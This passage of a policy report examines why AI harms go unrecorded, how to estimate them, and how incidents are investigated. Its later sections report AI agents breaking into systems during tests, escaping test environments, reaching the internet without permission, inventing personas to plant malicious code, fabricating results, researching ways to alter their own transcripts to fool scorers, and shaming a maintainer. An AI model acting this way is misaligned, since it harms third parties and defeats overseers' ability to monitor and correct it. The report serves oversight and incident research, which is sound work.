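All of these duties depend on someone first noticing the AI's role. Under Article 73, a provider must report as soon as it establishes a causal link between its system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. The 15-day limit starts when the provider or deployer becomes aware of the incident, and California's 15-day limit starts when the incident is discovered. Claude's break-in of January 2026 went unnoticed for about seven months, and no such deadline would have started during that time.

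The Dutch benefits office's case shows how late an organisation can become aware of a serious incident. If Article 73 had been in force, discrimination by the office's risk model could have counted as one, because it breached fundamental rights. But the data protection authority ruled eight months after the office had stopped using the model. If the office had recognised the problem only then, its report would have come too late to protect anyone the model selected.

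Companies' own monitoring reduces these delays but does not remove them. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. Those incidents were faults in the services, which engineers were already watching for, whereas a wrongly refused benefit would look like normal operation. The AI Act also requires providers to monitor high-risk systems after release but, as Mengesha and colleagues note, it doesn't specify how to analyse the results, so a company that looks less carefully will find less to report.

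### The case for a national database

The Future Society, an AI governance non-profit, wants the US government to run a national incident database. Bloomberg Government reports that the proposal would require companies to report deaths, disruption of critical infrastructure and threats involving weapons of mass destruction, while reporting near misses would be voluntary. Supporters say companies would learn from one another's failures, as airlines do. Officials would also no longer have to rely on the press.

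Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, an American think tank, objects that sweeping reporting requirements would burden companies and produce little useful information. He prefers reports on critical incidents involving specific capabilities. He also warns that reports could lead to lawsuits, which would make the policy hard to pass. The Future Society replies that a company with a record of reporting and fixing problems can use it in court to show that it acted reasonably.

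Sean McGregor, who founded the AIID, takes the fear of lawsuits more seriously. In *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* (2026), he explains that a victim's lawyer would ask a court to make the company hand over a frank internal account of what went wrong, so the companies that understand their failures best have the most reason not to write them down. He advises governments to begin with security incidents, where officials and companies already share information. A bill introduced in Congress in June 2026, H.R. 9333, would define the relevant terms and start with voluntary reporting.

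Wei and Heim looked at nine industries with established reporting systems and found that few systems both help an industry learn and hold companies to account, because fear of punishment deters reports. American aviation gives these two jobs to different agencies. NASA, which has no power over airlines, collects voluntary safety reports and can keep the reporter anonymous, while the aviation regulator handles enforcement. This seems a better way to address the fear of lawsuits than trusting companies to see reporting as a legal defence. But a victim who needs evidence for a claim would gain little from anonymous reports.

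Even a very good national database would mainly affect the later filters, disclosure and capture. In the invented credit example, perfecting both would raise the number of recorded cases from 4 to about 68 out of 10,000. The rest would still be missing because nobody had detected the harm, recognised the AI's part or kept a record. A database that began with security incidents would leave out credit cases like these altogether, along with wrongly suspended benefits.

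Pesticide reporting, another of Wei and Heim's examples, offers a way to reach some of them. American agencies receive reports from farm workers, doctors, hospitals and poison control centres, so the information doesn't depend on the manufacturer. The equivalent for automated decisions would let legal clinics and welfare advisers report an unexplained rise in refusals or accusations, like the one Steve Gray's clinic saw in Michigan, without having to prove that software caused it.

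## Estimating the harms that were never attributed to AI

No database includes a harm that nobody has connected to an AI system, because it fails one of the six filters a harm must pass to be listed. Researchers can't count these harms directly, but they can sometimes estimate how many there are, or at least whether they are becoming more common.

### Why a rising count can mislead

The number of harms in a database is the product of three quantities:

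recorded harms = exposure × harm rate × share recorded

Mengesha and colleagues point out that a raw count of recorded harms mixes exposure, the harm rate, and how often harms are recorded. Exposure is how often people or systems were in a position to come to harm, and the harm rate is how often that led to actual harm. If recorded chatbot harms double in a year, chatbots may have twice as many users, may be twice as dangerous, or may be getting twice as much press coverage.

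The share of harms that gets recorded can rise or fall. Public interest in AI brings more reports, but *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) adds that individual incidents may get less coverage as AI becomes routine. One prolific source can also distort a count. The largest block of cases in *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a catalogue of failures by AI agents, comes from a single research website, so agent failures could appear to increase in a year when that site simply published more. Harms that develop slowly hardly appear in the records. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), which covers 1,331 incidents involving children, notes that growing dependence on a chatbot rarely produces a reportable event.

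Harm from driverless cars can be measured better, because a regulator requires companies to report crashes and researchers can estimate the miles driven. American companies reported 537 crashes with injury or damage in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025, an increase of 90%. Mengesha and colleagues estimate that the cars drove 57 million miles in 2024 and 187 million in 2025, so crashes per million miles fell from about 9.4 to 5.5. The 2025 mileage is extrapolated largely from the figures of one company, Waymo. The comparison also depends on companies having reported the same share of crashes in both years, but the regulator relaxed its reporting order in June 2025.

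### Chatbots and self-harm

Nobody publishes either number for chatbots. Mengesha and colleagues tried to estimate both for conversations in which American users sought support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm. They counted a harm whenever the chatbot encouraged such thoughts or failed to discourage them, whether or not the person was later injured.

The AI Incident Database had only two individual cases for 2024 and six for 2025, and the OECD monitor had even fewer. The researchers therefore built their estimate in three steps from OpenAI's figures and web-traffic data.

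The estimate starts with the number of people in the United States who used any chatbot in a given week. That number was an estimated 34 million in January 2024 and 243 million in December 2025, based on ChatGPT's published user numbers, its share of web traffic and the share of its users who are American.

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.15% of users active in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. Among 34 million users, that would be 51,000 people a week.

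Finally, they used OpenAI's test results to estimate how often the chatbot responded badly: 60% of the time until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant conversations | 4 million | 12 million |
| Conversations with a harmful response | 2.4 million | 4 million |
| Share with a harmful response | 60% | 33% |

The total rose by about two-thirds, while harm per conversation fell by 44%. On these figures, conversations were becoming safer, but someone who looked only at the total would conclude that chatbots were becoming more dangerous.

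Yearly totals also don't show what happened within 2025. On the same assumptions, about 31,000 people a week received a harmful response in January 2024 (60% of 51,000) and about 29,000 in December 2025 (8% of 364,500). The weekly number would have risen until July 2025 and then dropped sharply.

### The assumptions behind the estimate

The weakest assumption is the share of bad responses. OpenAI chose test conversations that were likely to produce bad responses, and warns that the error rates are "not representative of average production traffic". The totals of 2.4 million and 4 million are therefore probably much too high. They also depend on which test the researchers use. The August 2025 version of GPT-5 failed 23% of one set of self-harm conversations, but 12.6% of a set on self-harm intent in OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025).

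The downward trend is more reliable than the totals, because a test that exaggerates harm by the same factor in both years still gives the right ratio. But the size of the fall is uncertain. Clinicians who compared responses found 52% fewer bad ones from the October model than from the older GPT-4o, while the case study assumes an 87% fall, from 60% to 8%. If the clinicians' figure applied from August 2025 onward, harm per conversation would have fallen by roughly 30% over the year instead of 44%.

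The estimate also depends on applying the 0.15% figure, which OpenAI published in October 2025, to every week since January 2024. The researchers also assumed that users of other chatbots behave like ChatGPT's users and get similar responses. That became riskier as ChatGPT's share of users fell from around 80% to around 60%. Character platforms, where users talk to invented personalities, are popular with teenagers and could be considerably worse than average.

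Mengesha and colleagues sort trends into four classes. "Mitigating" means exposure is rising while harm per exposure falls, and "escalating" means both are rising. In the other two classes, exposure is falling. To allow for error, they simulated many possible values for each estimate, having judged that the harm figures could be off by a factor of two in either direction and the exposure figures by a factor of 1.5. The result was 59% mitigating, 32% unclassifiable and 10% escalating.

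The 32% comes mostly from a cautious rule that moves weight to "unclassifiable" when the simulations differ on a trend's direction. Before that adjustment, harm per conversation falls in about four-fifths of the simulations. These percentages depend on error margins the researchers chose by judgement, so they are better read as moderate confidence than as measured odds.

### Attacks and scams

The same method failed for AI-enabled cyberattacks on large financial firms and for deepfake investment scams, both of which Mengesha and colleagues labelled unclassifiable. A chatbot company knows roughly how many users it has, but attackers don't publish how many people or firms they target, and most failed attempts go unreported.

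For cyberattacks, it was unclear even whether harm rose or fell. In Verizon's yearly collection of security incidents, confirmed breaches at large financial firms fell from 117 to 50, while breaches across the whole financial sector rose from 927 to 1,300. The fall could be explained by changes in which organisations supply Verizon's data each year. None of the available sources separates breaches by how much AI contributed.

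The data on scams are somewhat better. Complaints to the FBI about investment fraud rose from about 48,000 in 2024 to 73,000 in 2025, and about 4,400 of the 2025 complaints mentioned AI. Older surveys suggest that only 4.8% of American fraud victims complain to a government body or consumer bureau. If that rate applied here, the 4,400 complaints would represent about 92,000 victims. This estimate includes victims who didn't complain, but omits those who complained without realising that a video or voice was fake.

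### Capture–recapture

Researchers can estimate how many cases are missing from two incomplete lists from how much the lists overlap. The method is called capture–recapture because ecologists use it to count animals by marking and releasing one catch, then checking how many marked animals turn up in the next.

Suppose one list holds 120 AI harms, another holds 80, and 24 cases are on both. The first list has caught 24 of the second list's 80 cases, or 30%. If it catches 30% of all harms, its 120 cases imply a total of 400. *Estimating the number of homeless deaths in France, 2008–2010* uses the same formula:

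N = (A × B) / C = (120 × 80) / 24 = 400

where A and B are the lengths of the lists and C is the number of cases they share. Together the lists hold 176 different cases (120 + 80 − 24), so 224 are on neither.

The calculation works only if being on one list doesn't make a case more likely to be on the other. Incident databases break this condition because, as Mengesha and colleagues note, the AI Incident Database and the OECD monitor probably draw on many of the same news sources. If shared coverage raised the overlap from 24 to 48, the formula would give a total of 200 when the true number was still 400.

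Medical researchers have partial remedies for lists that depend on one another. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* recommends using at least three sources, so that researchers can examine the dependence. In *Capture-recapture analysis of all-cause mortality data in Bohol, Philippines*, researchers merged two closely linked official lists of deaths and compared the result with church records. Someone studying AI harms could likewise merge the news-based databases and compare the result with the files of legal clinics.

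Even with a better second list, capture–recapture estimates only the harms that had some chance of being listed, and some have no chance because nobody recognises them as AI harms. Suppose that, besides the 400 harms in the example, a hidden risk-scoring model wrongly caused another 600 people to lose their benefits. Both lists and their overlap would stay the same, so the formula would still give 400 when the true total is 1,000.

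### A test on AI agents' logs

Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, tested capture–recapture on a known number of AI agent actions. The test replayed recorded agent sessions and repeatedly stopped the programs that pass on the logs, so that some records disappeared. In the main set of runs, the estimate's 95% interval contained the true number of actions in 269 of 277 runs (97%). Theodoro had planned 300 runs but excluded 23 because of problems with their data. Counting all 23 as failures lowers the figure to 90%, which is too close to the 90% target to show that the method met it.

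The method worked because one source, unlike the two activity logs, recorded what had changed in the system by the end of each run. The logs lost records at the same moments, and when they were the only sources, the interval contained the true number in only 10 of the 277 runs. Two databases that miss the same stories have a similar weakness.

In separate simulations, Theodoro made the logs lose a fifth more of the actions that the final record couldn't show. The interval then contained the true number only 19% of the time, yet it was barely wider than before. Estimates of unrecognised AI harms are likely to have the same problem, since a case missing from one source is often missing from the others, and the estimate itself wouldn't reveal the error.

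Theodoro also found that the estimate was worse when records lacked exact identifiers and had to be matched by what the action did. News reports of AI harms have no shared identifier either. If a researcher failed to recognise half of the 24 shared cases in the example, the estimate would double to 800.

### Random audits

An auditor who rechecks a random sample of cases can find errors involving AI even if nobody suspected its use. Suppose an agency stops 50,000 payments in a year. The auditor rechecks 1,000 of them and finds 60 that were wrongly stopped and that, according to the agency's logs, a model had flagged. That 6% rate implies about 3,000 such cases that year, with a 95% range of roughly 2,300 to 3,700. The auditor would still need a comparison group to estimate how many of these people would have lost their payments without the model.

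Detecting rare harms requires very large samples. *Real-world safety and harms from patient-facing LLMs* (Reiter, 2026) describes a trial in which 100 patients used a Google chatbot before a medical appointment while physicians watched. The physicians never had to stop a session for safety, but zero events in 100 sessions is compatible with a true rate as high as 3%. OpenAI estimates that 0.05% of ChatGPT messages contain signs of suicidal thoughts, so a random sample of 10,000 messages would include about five such messages.

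A provider can use software to flag likely cases of harm, then have people review many of the flagged conversations and a smaller random sample of the rest. The random sample is essential because it shows what the software misses. Reviewers will disagree about what counts as harmful. The clinicians who assessed ChatGPT's responses agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time.

### Population surveys

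Surveys reach people who never complained, which is how researchers found the 4.8% complaint rate for fraud. Surveys can also measure exposure. *Use of Generic Large Language Model Chatbots for Mental Health Issues* cites estimates that roughly 25% to 50% of people use chatbots for their mental health. The range is wide partly because some surveys asked the general public and others asked only people who already used chatbots.

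People can report only what they know, so survey researchers who ask "Has AI harmed you?" would miss Osamor's constituents. They would do better to ask whether a benefit had stopped or a loan application had failed, and then, with the person's permission, check the organisation's records to see whether it used a model in the decision. Surveys also can't reach people who have died.

### Asking about AI use as a routine

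Sophie Rottenberg, 29, died by suicide in New York State in February 2025. According to NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026), neither her parents nor her therapist knew how serious her condition was. Months later, her best friend asked to see Sophie's laptop and found conversations showing that she had used ChatGPT as a therapist for months. Her mother believes that without the chatbot she would have confided more in the people around her. ChatGPT had also advised her to seek professional help, so its effect is hard to judge.

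A coroner who had asked the family about chatbots would have learned nothing, because they didn't know about the use. A routine inquiry has to include checking devices and accounts as well as asking relatives. Even then, official records can miss many cases. *Research Domain Criteria and Deaths by Suicide* reports that the main American registry of violent deaths records a mental disorder in perhaps fewer than half of suicides, while detailed studies of individual deaths find a mental or substance use disorder in more than 87%.

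Medical notes have a similar gap. Aarhus University's *New research* describes a search of the records of nearly 54,000 Danish psychiatric patients for words such as "chatbot" and "ChatGPT". Chatbot use seemed to have harmed 38 of the patients, most often by worsening their delusions. Søren Dinesen Østergaard, who led the research, thought there were many more cases than the search found, and that part of the increase in recorded cases over time came from greater awareness among staff.

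The notes mentioned chatbots for only 126 patients. If just 5% of the patients had used one, that would be about 2,700 people, so the notes would have missed more than 95% of users. The study still found 38 cases, while a news-based count might have found none. The OECD monitor's entry, *AI Chatbots Linked to Worsening Mental Health Symptoms in Vulnerable Patients* (2026), covers the study as a whole.

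*The Parallel Consultation*, a review of the research, found no validated way for doctors to screen patients for AI use. *The AWARE Framework for Assessing Patients’ Use of AI* proposes some questions to ask, including whether a patient has turned to AI in a crisis and what happened.

Investigators of accidents and frauds could ask, for example, whether software had recommended a dose or whether a caller's voice might have been cloned. They would also need answers from similar people who came to no harm. If a third of people who died by suicide had used a chatbot for support, and a third of comparable people who did not die by suicide had too, those figures would not be evidence that chatbots raise the risk.

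### How drug safety grades causes

Doctors who suspect that a drug harmed a patient also can't be sure what would have happened without it. Drug safety specialists grade how likely the drug is to have caused the harm, rather than answering yes or no. *Interrater agreement of two adverse drug reaction causality assessment methods* describes the World Health Organization's system, which has four grades (certain, probable, possible and unlikely) and two categories for cases with too little information.

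The grade depends on whether the timing fits, whether an illness or another drug could explain the reaction, and whether the patient improved after stopping the drug. For the top grade, doctors may also need to know whether the reaction returned when the patient took the drug again, according to *Causality, Severity, Preventability and Predictability Assessments Scales for Adverse Drug Reactions*.

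*Optimizing Large Language Models for Causality Assessment in Pharmacovigilance* (2026) sets out the Naranjo scale, which gives points for the answers to similar questions. A hypothetical patient would score +2 if their delusions worsened after weeks of chatbot use, +1 if the delusions eased when they stopped, and −1 if they had also been taking drugs that can cause delusions. The total is 2, which the scale rates as "possible". In *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, doctors reached a similar judgement about a real patient without using points, concluding that the chatbot was one of several interacting factors and not the primary cause.

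Incident databases could adopt such grades fairly easily. A researcher could then report a low count of the certain and probable cases, and a high count that also includes the possible ones. But specialists have never agreed on the best scale, and a 2008 review found 34 methods. Grading also leaves out cases that nobody reports. Reiter notes that many countries require reports of harm from medicines, but that no comparable requirement covered chatbots as of April 2026.

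The question about taking the drug again has no good equivalent for a chatbot user who has died, because an investigator can replay the conversation but not the person's reaction. Risk-scoring models are easier to retest than drugs, because an investigator with the model and the claimant's data can rerun the case, as the journalists did in Rotterdam.

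## What failed attribution means for monitoring advanced AI

The small number of serious incidents on record is a reason to expect little danger from advanced AI only to the extent that somebody would probably have noticed such incidents and attributed them to AI.

### What an empty record can rule out

Suppose that a certain kind of incident happens λ times a year on average, and that investigators notice each one and attribute it to AI with probability d. If the incidents are independent, the number on record follows a Poisson distribution, the usual model for rare events, with an average of λd. The chance that a year passes with no reports is

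P(no reports) = e^(−λd)

The largest λ that an empty year leaves open, at the 95% level, is the one that makes this chance 5%. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so

λ = 3/d

If investigators catch every incident, a year with no recorded incidents is compatible with up to 3 expected incidents. That limit rises to 6 if they catch half of incidents, 60 if they catch 5%, and 300 if they catch 1%.

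These limits are not estimates, and an empty year is still some evidence of low risk. Suppose someone considers 2 incidents a year and 20 incidents a year equally likely. An empty year raises the probability of the lower figure from 50% to 71% if d is 5%, and to more than 99.9% if d is 50%. Anyone who cites a clean record as evidence of low risk therefore needs an estimate of d.

Until July 2026, the public record showed no break-ins by Claude during tests, although at least four had happened. If each had a 5% chance of entering the record (d = 5%), the chance of missing all four would have been 81%. The actual value of d may have been close to zero, because Anthropic was not looking for break-ins and the victims it contacted had noticed nothing. When nobody is looking, an empty record puts no upper limit on how many incidents have happened.

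### Reasons to discount the alarm

Correcting for missed incidents can also exaggerate the danger. Suppose a database lists 10 incidents and d is 5%. Dividing 10 by 0.05 gives an estimate of 200 incidents. But if AI had no part in 4 of the 10, the estimate should be 6 divided by 0.05, or 120. The four false attributions added 80 to the estimate. Such errors are common enough to matter. News reports presented PromptLock as a criminal weapon when it was a university prototype, and 77 entries on chatbots and self-harm in the OECD monitor covered only three cases.

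Very large harms are also harder to miss. If d is 90% for disasters that kill thousands of people, a year with no recorded cases puts an upper limit of about 3 on the expected number that year. The lack of any recorded AI catastrophe is therefore good evidence that sudden catastrophes caused by AI have been rare or absent so far.

Larger harms are easier to notice, but size helps less with attributing them. People around the world knew about the strike on the school in Minab, but nobody has publicly established whether Claude contributed to it. The Dutch benefits scandal harmed tens of thousands of families, and it is still unknown how much of that harm the model caused. A lack of harms attributed to past systems is also weaker evidence about next year's systems, which will be able to do things that last year's could not.

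### What changes with advanced systems

Most harms in the incident databases had a victim outside the company who could complain. But an advanced system can do damage before release, on its developer's own network or during a test. METR argued in January 2025 that testing before release does not adequately manage the risk, because models can be dangerous before they are publicly deployed. If OpenAI's agents had stopped at the company's internal server in July 2026, outsiders might never have heard of them.

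Tests run by other organisations can cause harm too. In the most serious of the UK AI Security Institute's 19 cases from 122 test runs, an agent invented online personas to get malicious code into a real software project, according to Digital Trends.

Unlike a faulty drug or a risk-scoring model, advanced systems can also affect the records investigators rely on. The agents that attacked Hugging Face researched ways to alter their own transcripts because they expected an automated scorer to read them. Wijk and colleagues found only small, obvious experiments, but could not rule out tampering good enough to escape their searches. In October 2026, METR argued that companies should protect the tools they use to observe AI as security-critical infrastructure. If systems get better at hiding what they do, d will fall and a clean record will become weaker evidence each year.

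Investigators increasingly need AI to read these records as well. Wijk and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models known to have taken part in the attack. It produced well over a thousand pages of analysis and often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, its analysis did not explicitly state that an agent's behaviour had been plainly malicious. The team saw no sign that the model lied, but was not confident of detecting a lie. Repeating part of the analysis with another company's model would be a useful check, although two models can share a bias.

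Finally, one model can run as thousands of copies with the same flaws, so incidents are no longer independent, and 3/d limits the number of separate outbreaks rather than the number of agents. With d at 5%, a year with no recorded incidents could still have had 60 outbreaks, each involving perhaps hundreds of agents. Someone reading one agent's log may also miss what the group is doing. Sidhu and colleagues list as an open problem whether harm from one model across many deployments counts as one incident or many.

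### Searching public posts for scheming

One way to raise d is to look for incidents that journalists ignore. In *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) searched the social network X for signs of scheming, which they define as the covert pursuit of goals that differ from those of an AI system's developers or users. Many people post screenshots of odd behaviour by chatbots and agents, or links to the conversations.

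The researchers collected 3,391,950 posts from 12 October 2025 to 12 March 2026. Each mentioned AI, included an image or a link to a chat, and used words suggesting either scheming or shock. A cheap language model discarded 94.6% of them as clearly irrelevant. Claude Opus 4.6 then scored the remaining 183,420 from 0 to 9, with instructions to choose the lower score when in doubt. A score of 5 meant the post contained clear evidence of hidden or unwanted behaviour and an ordinary error was a less likely explanation. The researchers then merged posts about the same event, which reduced the 895 posts that scored at least 5 to 698 incidents.

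The highest score, an 8, went to an agent that had proposed a change to matplotlib, a widely used programming library. When the maintainer, Scott Shambaugh, rejected the change, the agent published a blog post shaming him. The agent's owner later released its instructions, which were not written to provoke this behaviour. Attribution was unusually easy here because the agent acted in public and its owner came forward.

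Of the 698 incidents, 516 scored exactly 5. Raising the threshold by one point would have left 182, so the total depends heavily on a one-point difference in scoring. To check the scoring, two experts rated 52 posts. Claude's agreement with their joint verdicts was 0.77, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, slightly higher than the 0.70 between the two experts. But 52 posts are far too few to reveal a small rate of false alarms. If Claude had wrongly passed 0.1% of the posts it scored, about 180 of the 895 that passed would be false alarms.

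Some of the evidence could also be fake. Screenshots are easy to forge, unlike shared chat links, and users may leave out the instruction that provoked the behaviour. The researchers told the model to mark down implausible posts, but accept that some false posts probably remain. They compare their data with Britain's system for patients to report side effects of medicines, where individual reports may be wrong but a pattern is worth investigating.

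The monthly number of incidents rose 4.9-fold, from 65 to 319. Posts that passed the first filter rose only 1.7-fold, and negative posts about AI in general rose 1.3-fold, so more talk about AI does not explain the whole increase. But those comparisons measure attention, and the study has no figure for how many people were running agents. If use of agents grew fivefold in those five months, the rate of incidents per use did not change.

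The method's most important limitation is that a user has to notice the behaviour before posting about it, so it misses any agent that successfully hides its actions. The 698 incidents are good evidence that behaviour once seen mainly in laboratory experiments also occurs in ordinary use, and that news-based databases miss most of it, but they can't be used to estimate how often scheming succeeds.

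### METR's incidents and reviews

METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, published in May 2026, documents 44 incidents inside AI companies in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Agents broke out of test environments, made up results and tried to hide what they had done. For the report, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to extensive non-public information. The incidents show that the problem is not confined to one company, but the count does not show how often it occurs.

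METR also reviews what companies conclude about their own risks. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) assesses the danger from misalignment, in which a model pursues goals its developer did not intend. Anthropic claims that experience with earlier models makes severe hidden misalignment unlikely in the new ones. This is close to the argument from a clean record, since it assumes that Anthropic would have noticed such misalignment before. The company also relies on studies of deliberately corrupted training, an analysis of how it trained the new models, and tests of their behaviour.

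Jurkovic and colleagues reviewed this part of the report for METR in October. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Limited capability is more reassuring than a clean record because testers can measure it directly, but that reassurance will end once the models improve.

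The reviewers saw examples withheld from the public version of Anthropic's report, which led them to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

METR's access has improved since that review, which relied on Anthropic's report alone. On 15 October, Anthropic announced that it was giving six METR staff nearly the same access to internal tools as its own risk assessors, along with company computers and a place to work. Anthropic cannot veto the publication of their risk analysis, according to *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026).

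In November, METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which concerns the danger from AI that does research and development itself. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. In May, METR (2026) had found that an earlier Anthropic report did not adequately support its conclusion that this kind of risk was very low.

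The public still sees little of the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep confidential information from rival developers. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk and to say which important evidence it could not discuss. Readers therefore know what kind of evidence is missing, but they have to trust METR's judgement of what it shows.

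### The terms of the investigation at OpenAI

After the Hugging Face intrusion, METR called for independent investigations into the root causes of the worst incidents. According to The Decoder, METR wants investigators to be able to run every model involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for earlier examples of the same behaviour. Ideally, they could also retrain a model without part of that data to see whether the behaviour disappears. METR accepts that a full investigation could take months, and suggests narrower ones to establish the basic facts sooner.

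OpenAI agreed to a narrower one. Wijk and colleagues planned to spend two days there, but OpenAI invited them back twice, and they spent six days in all. The agreed period ran from 26 June to 13 July, but nearly all the transcripts they read dated from its last week. They had seven questions to answer, including which models took part, how the agents had reasoned and whether the agents had hidden their actions.

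The investigators' scope did not include whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, how it had arisen in training, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. It also excluded OpenAI's safeguards, OpenAI's own investigation and its planned remedies. The investigators could not run the research model behind about 95% of the agents in the attack, because OpenAI had locked it away after the incident. They also depended on OpenAI to extract the data they asked for.

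At first the team had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. On the last return visit it received 1,196, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the message board. To check for gaps, the team drew 100 messages at random from the board and looked in the transcripts for the agent that wrote each one. This suggested that the transcripts covered a little over 90% of the activity there. This check is much stronger evidence than a company's assurance that its data are complete, though it could not detect agents that communicated only elsewhere.

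OpenAI could redact any non-public information. It limited the public version of the report to 30 direct quotations of the agents' reasoning. The private version had more than 100, and the investigators paraphrased some of the rest. They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000.

Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI compared this with the response to a plane crash. Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'* reports their September 2026 argument that government crash investigators have legal authority to compel evidence and preserve records, while the only outsiders to examine this incident did so "at OpenAI's discretion and with its consent".

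Wijk and colleagues regard the exercise as an excellent precedent and praise OpenAI for answering questions during a live investigation. They also disclose that they knew their report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this affected some decisions about drafting and redaction, though they stand by their conclusions. This disclosure makes the report more credible, but it also supports Arnold and Llerena's case, because an investigator with legal powers does not have to worry about being invited back.

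### Logs that outsiders can trust

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) recommends that developers and deployers keep the information needed to explain an incident and give it to investigators on request. This information includes a log of the agent's actions, system documentation and details of the tools the agent used. The agent's written reasoning can also help, but public incident databases rarely contain it.

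A log is more useful if nobody can change it unnoticed. One method is to store with each entry a hash of that entry and the previous hash:

hₙ = hash(entryₙ, hₙ₋₁)

Changing an old log entry changes every later hash. If an outside body regularly receives a copy of the latest hash, even the company can't change old entries unnoticed. But the hashes will still match if an entry was false from the start, as some were in the OpenAI transcripts. Investigators therefore also need a second record that the agent can't access, such as one kept by the network.

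The main objection to long retention is privacy. Sidhu and colleagues note that removing names may not be enough, because researchers have identified people in supposedly anonymous data. The objection is much weaker for a developer's internal tests, which mostly contain no customer conversations, so a retention rule could sensibly start there.

Analysis is also expensive. The work at OpenAI cost roughly $300 in model use for each of about 1,300 transcripts. Those transcripts were unusually long, but a company with millions of them can examine only a small fraction this closely.

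### Identifiers for agents

An agent identifier would work like a number plate. Each request from an agent would carry a signed tag with the name of the company operating it and a code for that run. A website would store the tag in its log. After a harm, the company could use the code to find the transcript, and entries such as "Model and operator unknown" in Transluce's list would become rarer.

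The tag would work best for agents that stay within their permitted channels. OpenAI's agents reached the internet without permission and attacked from a program belonging to another company's customer, so their requests might have carried no tag. Someone who runs an open-weight model can also leave the tag out. A missing tag, like a missing watermark, therefore wouldn't rule out the involvement of an AI system.

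Websites could refuse agents without a tag, but they would first have to distinguish agents from people, which might make anonymous browsing harder for everyone. A permanent code would also let websites follow one person's agent across sites. A new code for each run, which only the provider could link to an account, would prevent most of this tracking.

### A duty to search past records

Anthropic voluntarily searched its old test runs two days after OpenAI's disclosure. Lawmakers could require every large developer to search for a type of incident once one has reported it. This would uncover harms that no victim has noticed, which ordinary reporting laws do not.

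A short deadline could make such searches worse. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) cites the wish to disclose quickly as one reason for relying on the AI search that missed a batch of tests. A duty to search could also give companies a reason to keep fewer records, unless the law also required them to retain records.

Regulators would need to know how good a company's search for incidents was. They could hide artificial incidents among the transcripts and count how many the company finds. If it finds 80 of 100, the detection rate d is about 80%, and finding no real incidents would be compatible with an expected number below 4. The artificial incidents would have to differ from those already known.

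Outsiders have already run broadly similar tests on monitoring systems. In October 2026, METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's internal monitoring and found several new weaknesses.

### An investigating body with legal powers

Arnold and Llerena want Congress to create a federal body modelled on the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates transport accidents in the United States. The new body could demand documents and testimony, examine the systems involved and bring in outside experts such as METR. To limit the burden, it would investigate only after a clearly defined trigger and keep to that incident.

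Companies can object that an investigation would expose trade secrets or security weaknesses. Arnold and Llerena propose legal protection for certain confidential information. That seems better than letting the company decide what to redact, because officials could read evidence they were not allowed to publish. The investigating body would still need staff who can understand this evidence, and AI companies compete for the same people.

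Congress can already ask questions. Senator Josh Hawley, who is planning a subcommittee investigation, sent OpenAI 16 questions about the intrusion with a deadline of 1 October, according to IAPP. Written answers are useful, but the company composes them, and investigators who can inspect the transcripts and run the model don't have to rely on the company's description.

Legal powers would help less with open-weight models, whose developers hold no logs. The body would also depend on somebody noticing an incident first, so it would complement a duty to search but could not replace it.

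### Incidents as warnings or tests before release

In September 2026 three state lawmakers from California, New York and Illinois called the behaviour of OpenAI's agents a "warning shot". KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026) reports that the lawmakers asked the leading companies to agree on common safety rules. Other dangerous industries learn from small failures. Sidhu and colleagues point out that these industries systematically collect near misses, and that AI has no widely used equivalent. They add that real use produces failures that nobody thought to test for.

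The argument for prioritizing pre-release tests is that a real incident provides a warning only after something has gone wrong, and the warning helps only if someone correctly identifies the cause. Testers know how many runs they made, and they can repeat a run with one condition changed. Investigators of real incidents seldom have either advantage.

Tests are also limited because a model may behave differently when it recognises one. Shaffer Shane and colleagues give this as a reason to study real use, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* lists it among the limits of its own assessment. The events of 2026 also show that developers need to check a model before they use it internally, rather than waiting until release. The main model in the Hugging Face attack was a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, so a rule about testing before release might never have applied to it. Developers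 also need to seal off the tests themselves, since the harm in that case happened during one.

Learning from incidents is reasonable when the harm can be repaired and the victims are compensated, but testing has to come before a catastrophe because even one would be too many. Smaller incidents might still give warning, but only if someone recognises them. If ten of them came before a catastrophe, investigators would almost certainly attribute at least one to AI if d were 50%, but would have only a 40% chance of doing so if d were 5%.
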